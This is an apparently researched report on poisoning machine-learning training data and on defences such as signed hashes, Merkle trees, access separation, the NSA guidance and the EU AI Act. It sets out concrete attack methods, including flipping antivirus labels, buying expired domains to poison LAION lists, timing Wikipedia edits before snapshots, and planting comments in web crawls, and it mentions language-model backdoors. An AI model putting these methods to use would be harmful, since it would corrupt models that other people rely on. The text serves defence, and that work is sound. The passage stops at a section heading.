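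Analysts are the most careful source of labels, but there are few of them. Ceschin and colleagues call them a bottleneck, and *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) notes that one well-known system that learns from analysts' feedback needs a sustained labelling effort to work. An attacker can exploit this shortage if the company treats every alert that an analyst closes or never opens as harmless. The attacker can bury a real alert under hundreds of false ones so that it enters the training set as normal behaviour. The company should therefore keep unreviewed alerts out of the training data. It should also record who assigned each label and have a second analyst recheck a sample, which would help catch a dishonest colleague or a stolen account.

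Antivirus labels are easier to get in bulk. Many developers use VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus programs. They label a file as malware if enough of the programs flag it. Anyone can upload a file, so attackers can also create misleading records there. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) reports that hiding a small, well-known malicious file inside a harmless Android app caused about 20 antivirus programs, on average, to flag the app. The smallest hidden file was 22 bytes long.

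The programs correctly detected a known malicious file in the apps. But the machine-learning detectors in the study ignored the folder where the researchers had put it, so they trained on apps that looked ordinary but were labelled "malware". In a collection of about 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data cut the detectors' performance by 15% at low false-alarm rates. Poisoning 0.015% was enough to make them flag a harmless app of the attacker's choice, and in some configurations this took only five altered copies of the app.

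Checking the apps' origin might help. Altering an Android app invalidates its publisher's signature, so a developer could discard any copy of a known app whose signature does not match the official one. This would not stop an attacker who published an app of their own. Waiting for corrected verdicts would not help, since the hidden file really is there.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, describe an attack that does not need a folder the detector ignores. They changed a few bytes in Windows programs, chosen to make antivirus programs reverse their verdicts, and left the files almost unchanged as inputs to the detector. They trained eight detectors on a collection that included the altered files and tested whether the detectors misjudged 60 programs in their original form, half of them malware. The labels came from Microsoft Defender alone in one setting and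 from 13 antivirus programs in the other, where a file counted as benign only if all 13 agreed.

| Altered files per target | Share of training data per target | Targets misjudged, Defender labels | Targets misjudged, 13 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 98% | 92% |

Using 13 programs instead of one reduced the damage only modestly. Accuracy on other files barely changed, and the strongest of six defences still left 82% of the targets misjudged. At the highest setting, the altered files for all 60 targets together made up 3.7% of the training data. The experiment assumed that a developer would collect the files, which in practice depends on where the developer looks and how much they collect.

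On VirusTotal itself, the attack worked better at making harmless files look malicious than at making malware look harmless. Harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, well over the threshold of about 10 that developers commonly use for malware. Altered malware fell from 52 detections to 29, still far too many for a benign label.

Given these numbers, a developer could keep the average altered file of either kind out of the training set by labelling files as malware only above 30 detections and as benign only with no more than one or two, and by discarding the rest. This would also exclude new malware, which few antivirus programs recognise at first. The precaution may not keep working, because Yang and colleagues tailored their changes to only 13 antivirus programs and think that an attacker could extend the method to many more.

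Companies and volunteers exchange threat reports, which list malicious addresses, domain names and files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes such crowdsourced feeds as a natural place for an attacker to inject data, even one who does not control the labels.

The usual defence is to look for agreement between feeds. Mahlangu, January and colleagues, in a paper on poisoned threat intelligence from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, propose checking each report against related indicators and favour scoring sources by reputation. They concede that their approach depends on trusted sources and that the situation changes completely if poisoned data imitate trusted data. Agreement can also mislead, because feeds copy from one another. If five feeds list a domain as malicious because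 they all copied the same volunteer, the company has one source, and should apply the limit to the volunteer rather than to each feed.

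## Securing stored training data

Training data can sit on a server for months or years, where checks on its source do not protect it. An administrator could move 200 phishing emails from the spam folder to the ham folder in a few seconds. Every email would still be authentic, but the spam filter would learn the wrong label for each one at the next retraining. Ordinary computer security controls do not prevent every such change, but they let a company notice an unapproved one before it trains on the data.

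### Hashing and signing the files

When a batch of data arrives, the company computes a hash of every file. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte code whatever the size of the file. If someone later changes a single letter in an email, its new hash will not match the original.

*A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) classes the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 as broken. The main danger for training data is a collision, where two files have the same hash. A supplier could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, submit the harmless one for review, and have an accomplice swap them later.

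Hashes alone do not protect against an attacker who can write to the server, because the attacker can change a file and then replace its hash. The company should therefore sign a list of the hashes. The signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who edits a file and the list cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the company must keep that key off the storage server.

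The signed list of file hashes should also record each file's location and label. In a spam archive, for example, the folder is often the label, so moving an email changes the training data without changing the file. The check should confirm that every listed file is present and no unlisted files are, because adding or deleting a file leaves the other hashes unchanged. The list also needs a version number. Without one, an attacker could restore an old dataset along with its validly signed list, bringing back bad files that the company had removed.

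### Verifying one file among a million

The hashes of 1,048,576 files take up about 33.5 megabytes. If the company signs the whole list, anyone verifying a single file needs all of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The company joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 524,288 new hashes, and then repeats this with the new hashes. After 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root, and the company signs only that.

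With eight files, the tree takes three rounds, so an auditor needs three other hashes to verify file 5. The auditor hashes file 5 and combines the result with the hash of file 6, then with the combined hash of files 7 and 8, and then with the combined hash of files 1 to 4. If the final hash equals the signed root, file 5 has not changed.

Each doubling of the number of files adds one round of hashing, and so one more hash to the proof. Verifying one file among 1,048,576 (2^20) therefore takes 20 further hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the signed root.

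Updates also take little computation. As Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry*, a changed block affects only the hashes on the path from that block to the root. In this example, the company would recompute 21 hashes instead of about 2.1 million.

*Sentry* also uses lattice hashing, which converts each item's hash into a row of numbers and adds the rows together. To add or remove an item, the company adds or subtracts that item's row. This suits a dataset that changes every week, but unlike a tree, the total does not provide a short proof for a single file.

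### Recording every change

The NSA and its partner agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision. They also recommend keeping a signed, append-only record of changes.

One way to build such a record is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If entry 40 records that an employee relabelled 300 emails, and the employee later edits that entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, the employee would have to rewrite entry 41 as well, whose hash would then no longer match the one in entry 42, and so on to the end of the record.

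An administrator who controls the whole record could rewrite it without detection. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor. A rewritten record would not match the auditor's copy. If the company sends the hash every hour, the administrator could still alter the last hour's entries without detection.

The agencies also advise against overwriting data. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, for example, the company should store the result as a new entry and document the change. This takes more storage but keeps the original available for comparison.

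### Separating the people who add, approve and train

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, recommend that only trusted users be able to modify and validate training data. It is safer still if no single person can do both. Role-based access control is a convenient way to arrange this. It attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals, so someone who changes jobs automatically loses the old permissions.

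| Role | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collector, usually a program | Add new files to a holding area | Change approved files, sign |
| Approver | Inspect the holding area, sign a new version | Add or edit files |
| Training program | Read approved versions | Change data, sign |
| Storage administrator | Maintain servers and backups | Sign |

To plant a file, an attacker now has to get it past an approver or steal two accounts. The administrator in the earlier example can still move the 200 emails but cannot sign a list that matches their new locations.

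### Checking before every training run

Before training, the program should verify the signature, compare the version number with the latest entry in the record of changes, and hash the files. It should train only if everything matches. The NSA and its partners advise developers to abort the run if the database fails its certificate check, and then to audit all of it. Hashes for individual files shorten that audit because they show which files changed.

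The program should verify the files as late as possible before reading them. If it verifies them at midnight and reads them at six, an attacker has six hours to alter them. Gan and Ghodsi recommend verifying data regularly, ideally before every use, and built their system to do so as it loads data into the memory of the training processors.

Hashing takes little time compared with training. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 250 megabytes a second, so a 10-terabyte dataset would take about 11 hours. Splitting the dataset's files across 32 processor cores would cut this to about 20 minutes if the storage could keep up. *Sentry* moves the hashing to graphics processors, which made it up to 180 times faster for datasets in the researchers' tests.

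If a failed signature check stops training, an attacker who cannot forge a signature could still change one byte of the data every week and prevent the filter from ever learning about new spam. A failing disk could have the same effect. The company therefore needs a second copy of the data, under a different administrator, from which it can restore the damaged files.

### Integrity, truth and secrecy

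A valid signature shows integrity, meaning that the data have not changed since someone signed them, but it does not show that they were true at the time. If an approver signs an archive that wrongly labels a supplier's invoices as spam, the signature is still valid. The NSA and its partners similarly note that content credentials, which are signed records of an image's origin and edits, provide context but do not show whether the content is true.

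Encryption stops people without the key from reading data, while signing makes changes to the data detectable. A company can use either without the other. If it signs an archive but does not encrypt it, a thief could read the data but could not change it undetected.

Encrypting an archive of training data without signing it may not protect it from edits. Some ways of using AES, the standard encryption method, allow an attacker to flip chosen bits in a file without being able to read it. Others detect such changes, but anyone who shares the secret key can still produce a file that passes the check. With public-key encryption, even an outsider can encrypt a poisoned file, because the encryption key is public.

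### An insider who approves data

Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A saboteur with approval rights can sign poisoned files, which will then pass every later check. The NSA and its partners say that a signed, append-only record helps ensure that nobody can manipulate data undetected. Such a record shows who approved a file, but not whether that person acted honestly.

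The company could require two people to approve each file, which would force the insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague but would double the work of reviewing. It would take less work for a second person to recheck a random 5% of approvals. If the insider approved 100 poisoned files, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance rises to 36% for 20 files and 77% for five, the number of altered apps that was enough in some of the Android experiments.

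These odds hold only if the second reviewer recognises a poisoned file on sight, which is an optimistic assumption for a well-made one, and if people review files individually. With a million files, approvers probably sign off whole batches after automatic checks and a quick look at a few examples, so an insider may not need approval rights to get poisoned files through.

The record is more useful after someone has caught the insider. The company can then list everything that person approved, remove it from the training set and have somebody else review it.

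### A compromised preprocessing script

Raw data usually pass through a script before training. For a spam filter, the script might strip out formatting, remove duplicates and count words. An attacker who changes the script could make it drop every legitimate email that mentions a certain supplier. The signed originals would remain intact, and if the company signs the script's output automatically, the poisoned data would also carry a valid signature.

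Signing the script and checking the signature before each run would catch a direct edit. The attacker could instead alter a software library that the script uses, so the company has to record the libraries' versions and hashes as well. Counting the emails before and after each run also helps. If 10,000 went in and 9,940 came out, the script should record what happened to the other 60.

The strongest check is to run a reviewed copy of the script on a separate machine, starting from the signed originals, and compare the hashes of the two outputs. This works only if the same input always produces exactly the same output, so any random choice, such as the order of the files, needs a recorded seed.

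A processing step can be difficult to repeat exactly. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantisation, which rounds a model's parameters to save memory. They tried to recreate published files from four model collections that disclosed their inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in one common format. After they supplied two missing settings, including a detail of how the software handles decimal arithmetic, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another.

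Cleaning text involves much less decimal arithmetic, so it is probably easier to repeat. But a matching hash proves only that both machines ran the same process. If the reviewer approved a script containing the malicious line, both machines will produce the same poisoned data.

### A dataset that was poisoned before signing

The controls in this section do not stop the SpamBayes attack, because the company hashed and signed the dictionary emails correctly and nobody altered them afterwards. A signature also doesn't protect against poison in a downloaded dataset if the publisher missed it before signing. The hashes that curators attach to files listed by web address can't detect poison that was already in the files when the hashes were computed.

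The NSA and its partners recommend that buyers of datasets and models consider requiring providers to formally certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. An honest provider can still sign that certificate for a dataset containing undiscovered poison, which only an examination of the data could reveal.

Signing stored data still helps when the data is already poisoned, because it lets the company verify exactly what it trained on. When somebody discovers the poison months later, the company can find out which models were trained on it.

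### Finding the affected models and retraining

The company keeps the signed list for every version of the dataset and records which version, script and settings produced each model, so that it can trace a bad file. Keeping old versions takes little space if the company stores each file once, however many versions include it. The hashes for 52 weekly versions of a million-file dataset take up about 1.7 gigabytes.

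Suppose the company discovers that a file has been poisoning its spam filter for 13 weeks. A search for the file's hash finds 13 versions of the dataset and the 13 filters trained on them. The company also has to trace anything built from those filters, such as a model that another team trained further or a dataset that the filters helped to label. Spam that a poisoned filter let through may also have entered later training sets labelled as legitimate email, and removing the original file will not correct those labels.

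The company can switch back to the last clean filter within minutes, but that filter will not recognise the past three months' spam. Meanwhile, the company removes the file, checks everything else from the same source, signs a new version and retrains once on the current data, without having to rebuild all 13 filters.

Retraining a spam filter is cheap, but for a large language model the cost of retraining may decide whether recovery is practical. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens would therefore need about 2 × 10^22 operations. If a rented processor performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training would take roughly 11,000 processor-hours and cost about $22,500. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would cost 10,000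 times as much, or about $225 million. These figures leave out staff, failed runs and later training stages.

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they could resume from the last one saved before the model was trained on a poisoned document. This hardly helps when poisoned documents are spread randomly through the training data, because with 250 of them, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through.

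Checkpoints save more retraining when the poison came from a source used late in training. This conflicts with the advice to train on the least trusted sources first so that later clean data can weaken a backdoor. A developer who follows that advice will have to redo almost all of the training if one of those sources turns out to be poisoned.

Another option is to train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. One bad file would then affect one model, so the company would retrain only that one, using a twentieth of the data if there were 20 equal parts. But each model would train on less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

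### Signing tools in 2026

Several current tools build on Sigstore, a system originally made for signing software. Sigstore ties a signature to an existing online identity, so that developers do not have to manage a long-lived secret key, and records the signature in a log that outsiders can check. Sigstore Model Signing applies this to AI models by signing a list of the hashes of all the released files. Nvidia signs models in its NGC catalogue in a similar way. *Sentry*, a research system also built on Sigstore, covers datasets as well as models.

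Other tools describe a model's history. CycloneDX ML-BOM is a format for listing a model's components. An individual proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, would record hashes of the original model, the quantised version and the quantisation software, but it has not been adopted as a standard.

Liu and Tsai point out that the developer's signature covers only the original model, but many people run a quantised copy made by somebody else. A dishonest third party could put a backdoor in the copy and sign it with its own key, and the signature would be valid. To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes.

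There seem to be no published figures on how many datasets or models carry signatures. The closest measurement is Liu and Tsai's audit of 198 popular collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, partly because the file format has no field for it, and only 19 stated which release of the quantisation software they used. The audit shows how rarely outsiders can check the last processing step, but it did not measure how many publishers sign their models. By comparison, independent tests can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers have worked for a decade on making this possible.

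### The ten steps in the 2025 guidance

The NSA published its May 2025 guidance with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. The guidance's ten steps are advisory and cover data theft as well as poisoning.

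| Step | Bearing on poisoning |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Direct: reduces exposure and helps trace bad data |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Direct: reveals changed files |
| 3. Sign data and revisions | Direct: shows who approved each change |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Partial: can protect scripts and data during processing |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Direct for access control; classification mainly protects secrets |
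| 6. Encrypt data | Partial: mainly hides data, though encrypted connections also block tampering in transit |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Partial: makes break-ins harder |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mixed: some limit the influence of single examples, but shared training adds participants who could cheat |
| 9. Delete data securely | None, and early deletion hinders recovery |
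| 10. Reassess risks regularly | Indirect: can reveal weak controls |

Steps 1, 2, 3 and the second half of step 5 provide most of the protection against poisoning. A company with limited money should probably start with these steps, and with signing in particular, because it makes the other records trustworthy.

None of the ten steps specifically requires checking for poisoned examples. The agencies cover that in a separate part of the document, on maliciously modified data, which recommends anomaly detection and sanitisation before every training run. Someone who followed only the ten steps could therefore securely store a dataset that was already poisoned.

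Step 3 also recommends signatures that can resist quantum computers, which might one day break the signature methods in common use and let an attacker forge approvals on old data. This is a distant concern for a spam filter that retrains every week, but it matters more for archives that a company expects to train on for decades.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An ordinary spam filter would probably not qualify. Two of the Act's articles are relevant to training data.

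Article 10 of the EU AI Act concerns data quality. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to manage how they collect, label, clean and update data, and where the data come from. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article does not mention poisoning, hashes or signatures, so a company could meet its requirements with a well-documented archive that anyone on the IT staff could secretly edit.

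Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It leaves the choice of measures to the developer, though signed lists and access controls would be an obvious way to show compliance.

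The EU Artificial Intelligence Act is less clear about insiders. The general security duty in Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not obviously describe an employee with approval rights. The sentence on data poisoning does not specify the attacker, so it may cover employees. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

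Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It adds that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect more time if the standards are late again.

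Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment system that a private firm starts using in November 2027 could therefore stay outside both articles as long as its design does not change significantly.

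## Public datasets: whether to avoid them or check them

A company can sign and lock up its own archive, but it has no such control over a dataset it downloads. Many public datasets consist of pages and pictures that strangers put on the web, and the simplest defence is to avoid these datasets. Avoiding them makes sense if strangers can change the data, nobody will notice the change before training, and the developer has other data to use instead. If developers can catch changes in time, they can check the data and keep using it. If they have no substitute, they have to check it as well as they can.

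Whether strangers can change a dataset unnoticed depends on its type. A curated list of web addresses gives the location of each item, and developers download the items themselves. A snapshot is a copy of a crowd-edited site, such as Wikipedia, taken on a certain date. A raw web crawl contains whatever a program collected by following links, and usually nobody has looked at the pages.

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has already got bad examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could do this to datasets distributed as lists or snapshots, and what it would cost.

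### Lists of web addresses

Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of web addresses, because pictures take up a lot of storage and distributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about five billion pictures. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures, which take up several hundred terabytes.

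The picture at an address can change after the curators have listed it. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name. The new owner can put any picture at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will receive the new picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different data.

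The attacker cannot alter the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose domains according to the captions of the pictures they hosted. To make a model mistake a certain photograph for an apple, the attacker rents domains that used to host pictures with "apple" in the caption and puts the photograph at the address of each of those pictures.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, found the expired ones that were for sale, and calculated how many pictures an attacker could control by buying the best-value domains first. The last column of the table is the share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

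| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy (at least) | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |

The paper's text gives the share of a dataset that an attacker could control for $1,000 as 0.02% to 0.79%, slightly higher than in its table, but the difference hardly affects the argument. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new lists are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would already have bought control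 of 0.1% of it on the day of its release.

These shares are large enough for an attack to succeed. On their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset per target, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. For six of the ten targets, the model misidentified the chosen photograph in the way the researchers intended. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter classify harmless pictures as explicit about nine times out of ten. For each attack, the domains for all ten targets would have cost no more than $1,000.

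An attack also needs victims who download the list after the domains change hands. To count them, the researchers rented six expired domains from each dataset, served error messages instead of pictures, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

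The proposed defence is for the curator to publish a hash of every picture, so that the download program can discard any picture that has changed. This works against split-view poisoning, but it also discards pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes or recompresses its images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the Conceptual Captions list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who insisted on a match would lose 62% of the surviving pictures.

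Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep most of these pictures, but attackers can design pictures that fool them. Another compromise would be to keep a changed picture only if registration records show that its domain has had the same owner since the curators compiled the list. That would block buyers of expired domains while keeping most resized images. It would not stop a hacker or a dishonest owner.

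After the researchers contacted them, the curators of six of the ten datasets, including four from LAION, published SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. LAION-400M's curators made its hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

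Publishing hashes does not ensure that anyone will check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend that curators also re-download their own lists periodically and remove or review anything that has changed.

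If a list includes hashes, a developer will notice a change in time, provided they turn on the hash check and can do without the data that fails it.

### Snapshots of crowd-edited sites

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who edited articles at random times would rarely affect a training set. But Wikipedia does not allow programs to crawl the live site, so developers use the snapshots it publishes. It starts copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of every month. If an article contains a malicious edit when it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later.

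An attacker can predict when a given article will be copied. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at a pace that barely changes from one snapshot to the next. If the program reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after starting last time, it will probably take about as long to reach it this time. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. They call an attack timed this way frontrunning.

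The attacker wants to edit a page before it is copied, but late enough that no editor has time to undo the change. The researchers combined the timing errors with 18 months of editing records, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit will get into the Wikipedia snapshot. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would therefore mean editing every article, which Wikipedia's limits on editing and bans on abusive users would prevent, as the researchers acknowledge. Getting 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would take about 3,850 edits at these odds. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing neglected articles or repeating an edit after somebody removed it. The 6.5%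 estimate comes entirely from past records, because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test.

Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because small editions are quicker to copy and so easier to predict. The estimates for the 35 editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Reliance on Wikipedia varies widely in English too. It supplied over 75% of the words that Google's language model BERT trained on, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset.

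One proposed defence is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit would be live for about a tenth of the copying period, and roughly 90% of attempts would fail. Comparing the remaining 10% success rate with the 6.5% estimated for the current system doesn't show how much random order would help, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious lower bound and the 10% is based on an average. Random order would also be less effective against someone who used many accounts to keep restoring the edit.

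Wikipedia could protect its snapshots more thoroughly by holding each one for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

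The researchers told Wikipedia's operators about the problem before publishing. The operators acknowledged it, but there is no clear evidence that they adopted either defence. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners still said the snapshots were taken at known times and recommended both defences, although the agencies may simply have relied on the 2023 paper.

Developers can filter vandalism out of Wikipedia data themselves, because the site publishes the full history of every article. They can download a snapshot, wait a few weeks, and discard any passage that an editor has since removed as vandalism. However long they wait, this method will miss edits that nobody notices, such as a subtle falsehood in an article with few readers.

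### Raw web crawls

A web crawl has no original copy that curators have checked and no moderator to correct it. Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the Dolma 3 dataset and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb.

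Anyone with a website can publish text for crawlers to collect, but an attacker doesn't need a website. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where outsiders can add text to other people's pages. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a page in the crawl would end up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages had a comment section.
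- 71.9% of simulated comments were still there after the software had extracted the main text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages containing them passed the filters used for Dolma 3, which check length, repetition, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need to attempt about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the dataset. One who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, if all the sites accepted the comments. Login requirements, moderation and spam filters would raise both numbers. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of blogging software, and a dataset with different filters could give a different result. Advertisements were not a viable route, because the pages that the crawler stores do not include their text.

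To test whether such comments would change a model, they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. Up to 0.1% of the tokens came from text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After the usual further training to follow instructions, which used clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept a gap of 7.4 points. Planted opinions therefore seem to fade with later training, especially in larger models. By contrast, the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived later training, possibly because ordinary training examples often involve a model's general preferences but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

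Defences for crawls are less developed. Developers could strip out comments before training or filter them separately, though this would lose useful discussions. They could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text as suspicious. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. The NSA and its partners also recommend this.

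Agreement between sites is hard to use as a check on ordinary text. Two honest articles about the same event share few sentences, so a program would have to compare their claims. The check would also throw out anything that only one site covers, including much local news and specialist knowledge. An attacker could fake agreement by running many sites, as in a Sybil attack. Carlini and colleagues left the details of such a check to future work. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to vet it.

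### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have openly tried to poison AI systems through the web. To succeed, they have to publish the material, a crawler has to collect it, it has to pass a developer's filters, and training on it has to change the model. There is much better evidence for the early steps than for the last one.

Poison Fountain, a web service that generates flawed code and text, appeared around the start of 2026. Volunteers can configure their websites to send its output to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and repeats an anonymous source's claim that its members work for large American AI companies.

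For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three people checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found false facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of them. The researchers then searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from the service, all from the developer's own address. The one independent website they found running Poison Fountain was not in the archives.

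Filters would have removed little of the flawed code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the public filtering steps for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, which this code does. StarCoder2's data come from code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the flawed code to one.

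Researchers tested filters for ordinary text on the output of a tarpit, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of output that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes is in FineWeb, a dataset that developers can download and train on.

None of this shows that a model has changed. Poison Fountain spreads general errors without a trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the training data. Fourteen documents are a negligible share of a web crawl. But the evidence is incomplete because AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect. A crawler that visits the participating sites more often than Common Crawl could have collected far more.

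The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the sites might be aimed at AI systems, because they publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5% of answers from four chatbots, mostly on subjects that reliable sites had barely covered.

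Both studies tested finished chatbots, many of which search the web before answering. Some of the answers linked to the network's articles, and those answers probably came from a search. To show that the network had influenced training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without its articles. Only the developers could easily do this.

Two other cases also look like the result of search rather than training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters with himself at the top. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, too soon for anyone to have trained and released a new model on it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reports that the search engine's AI-written answers said Donald Trump had died of rabies, partly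 because activists on Reddit had been spreading a false story that J.D. Vance had died of it.

### Whether a substitute exists

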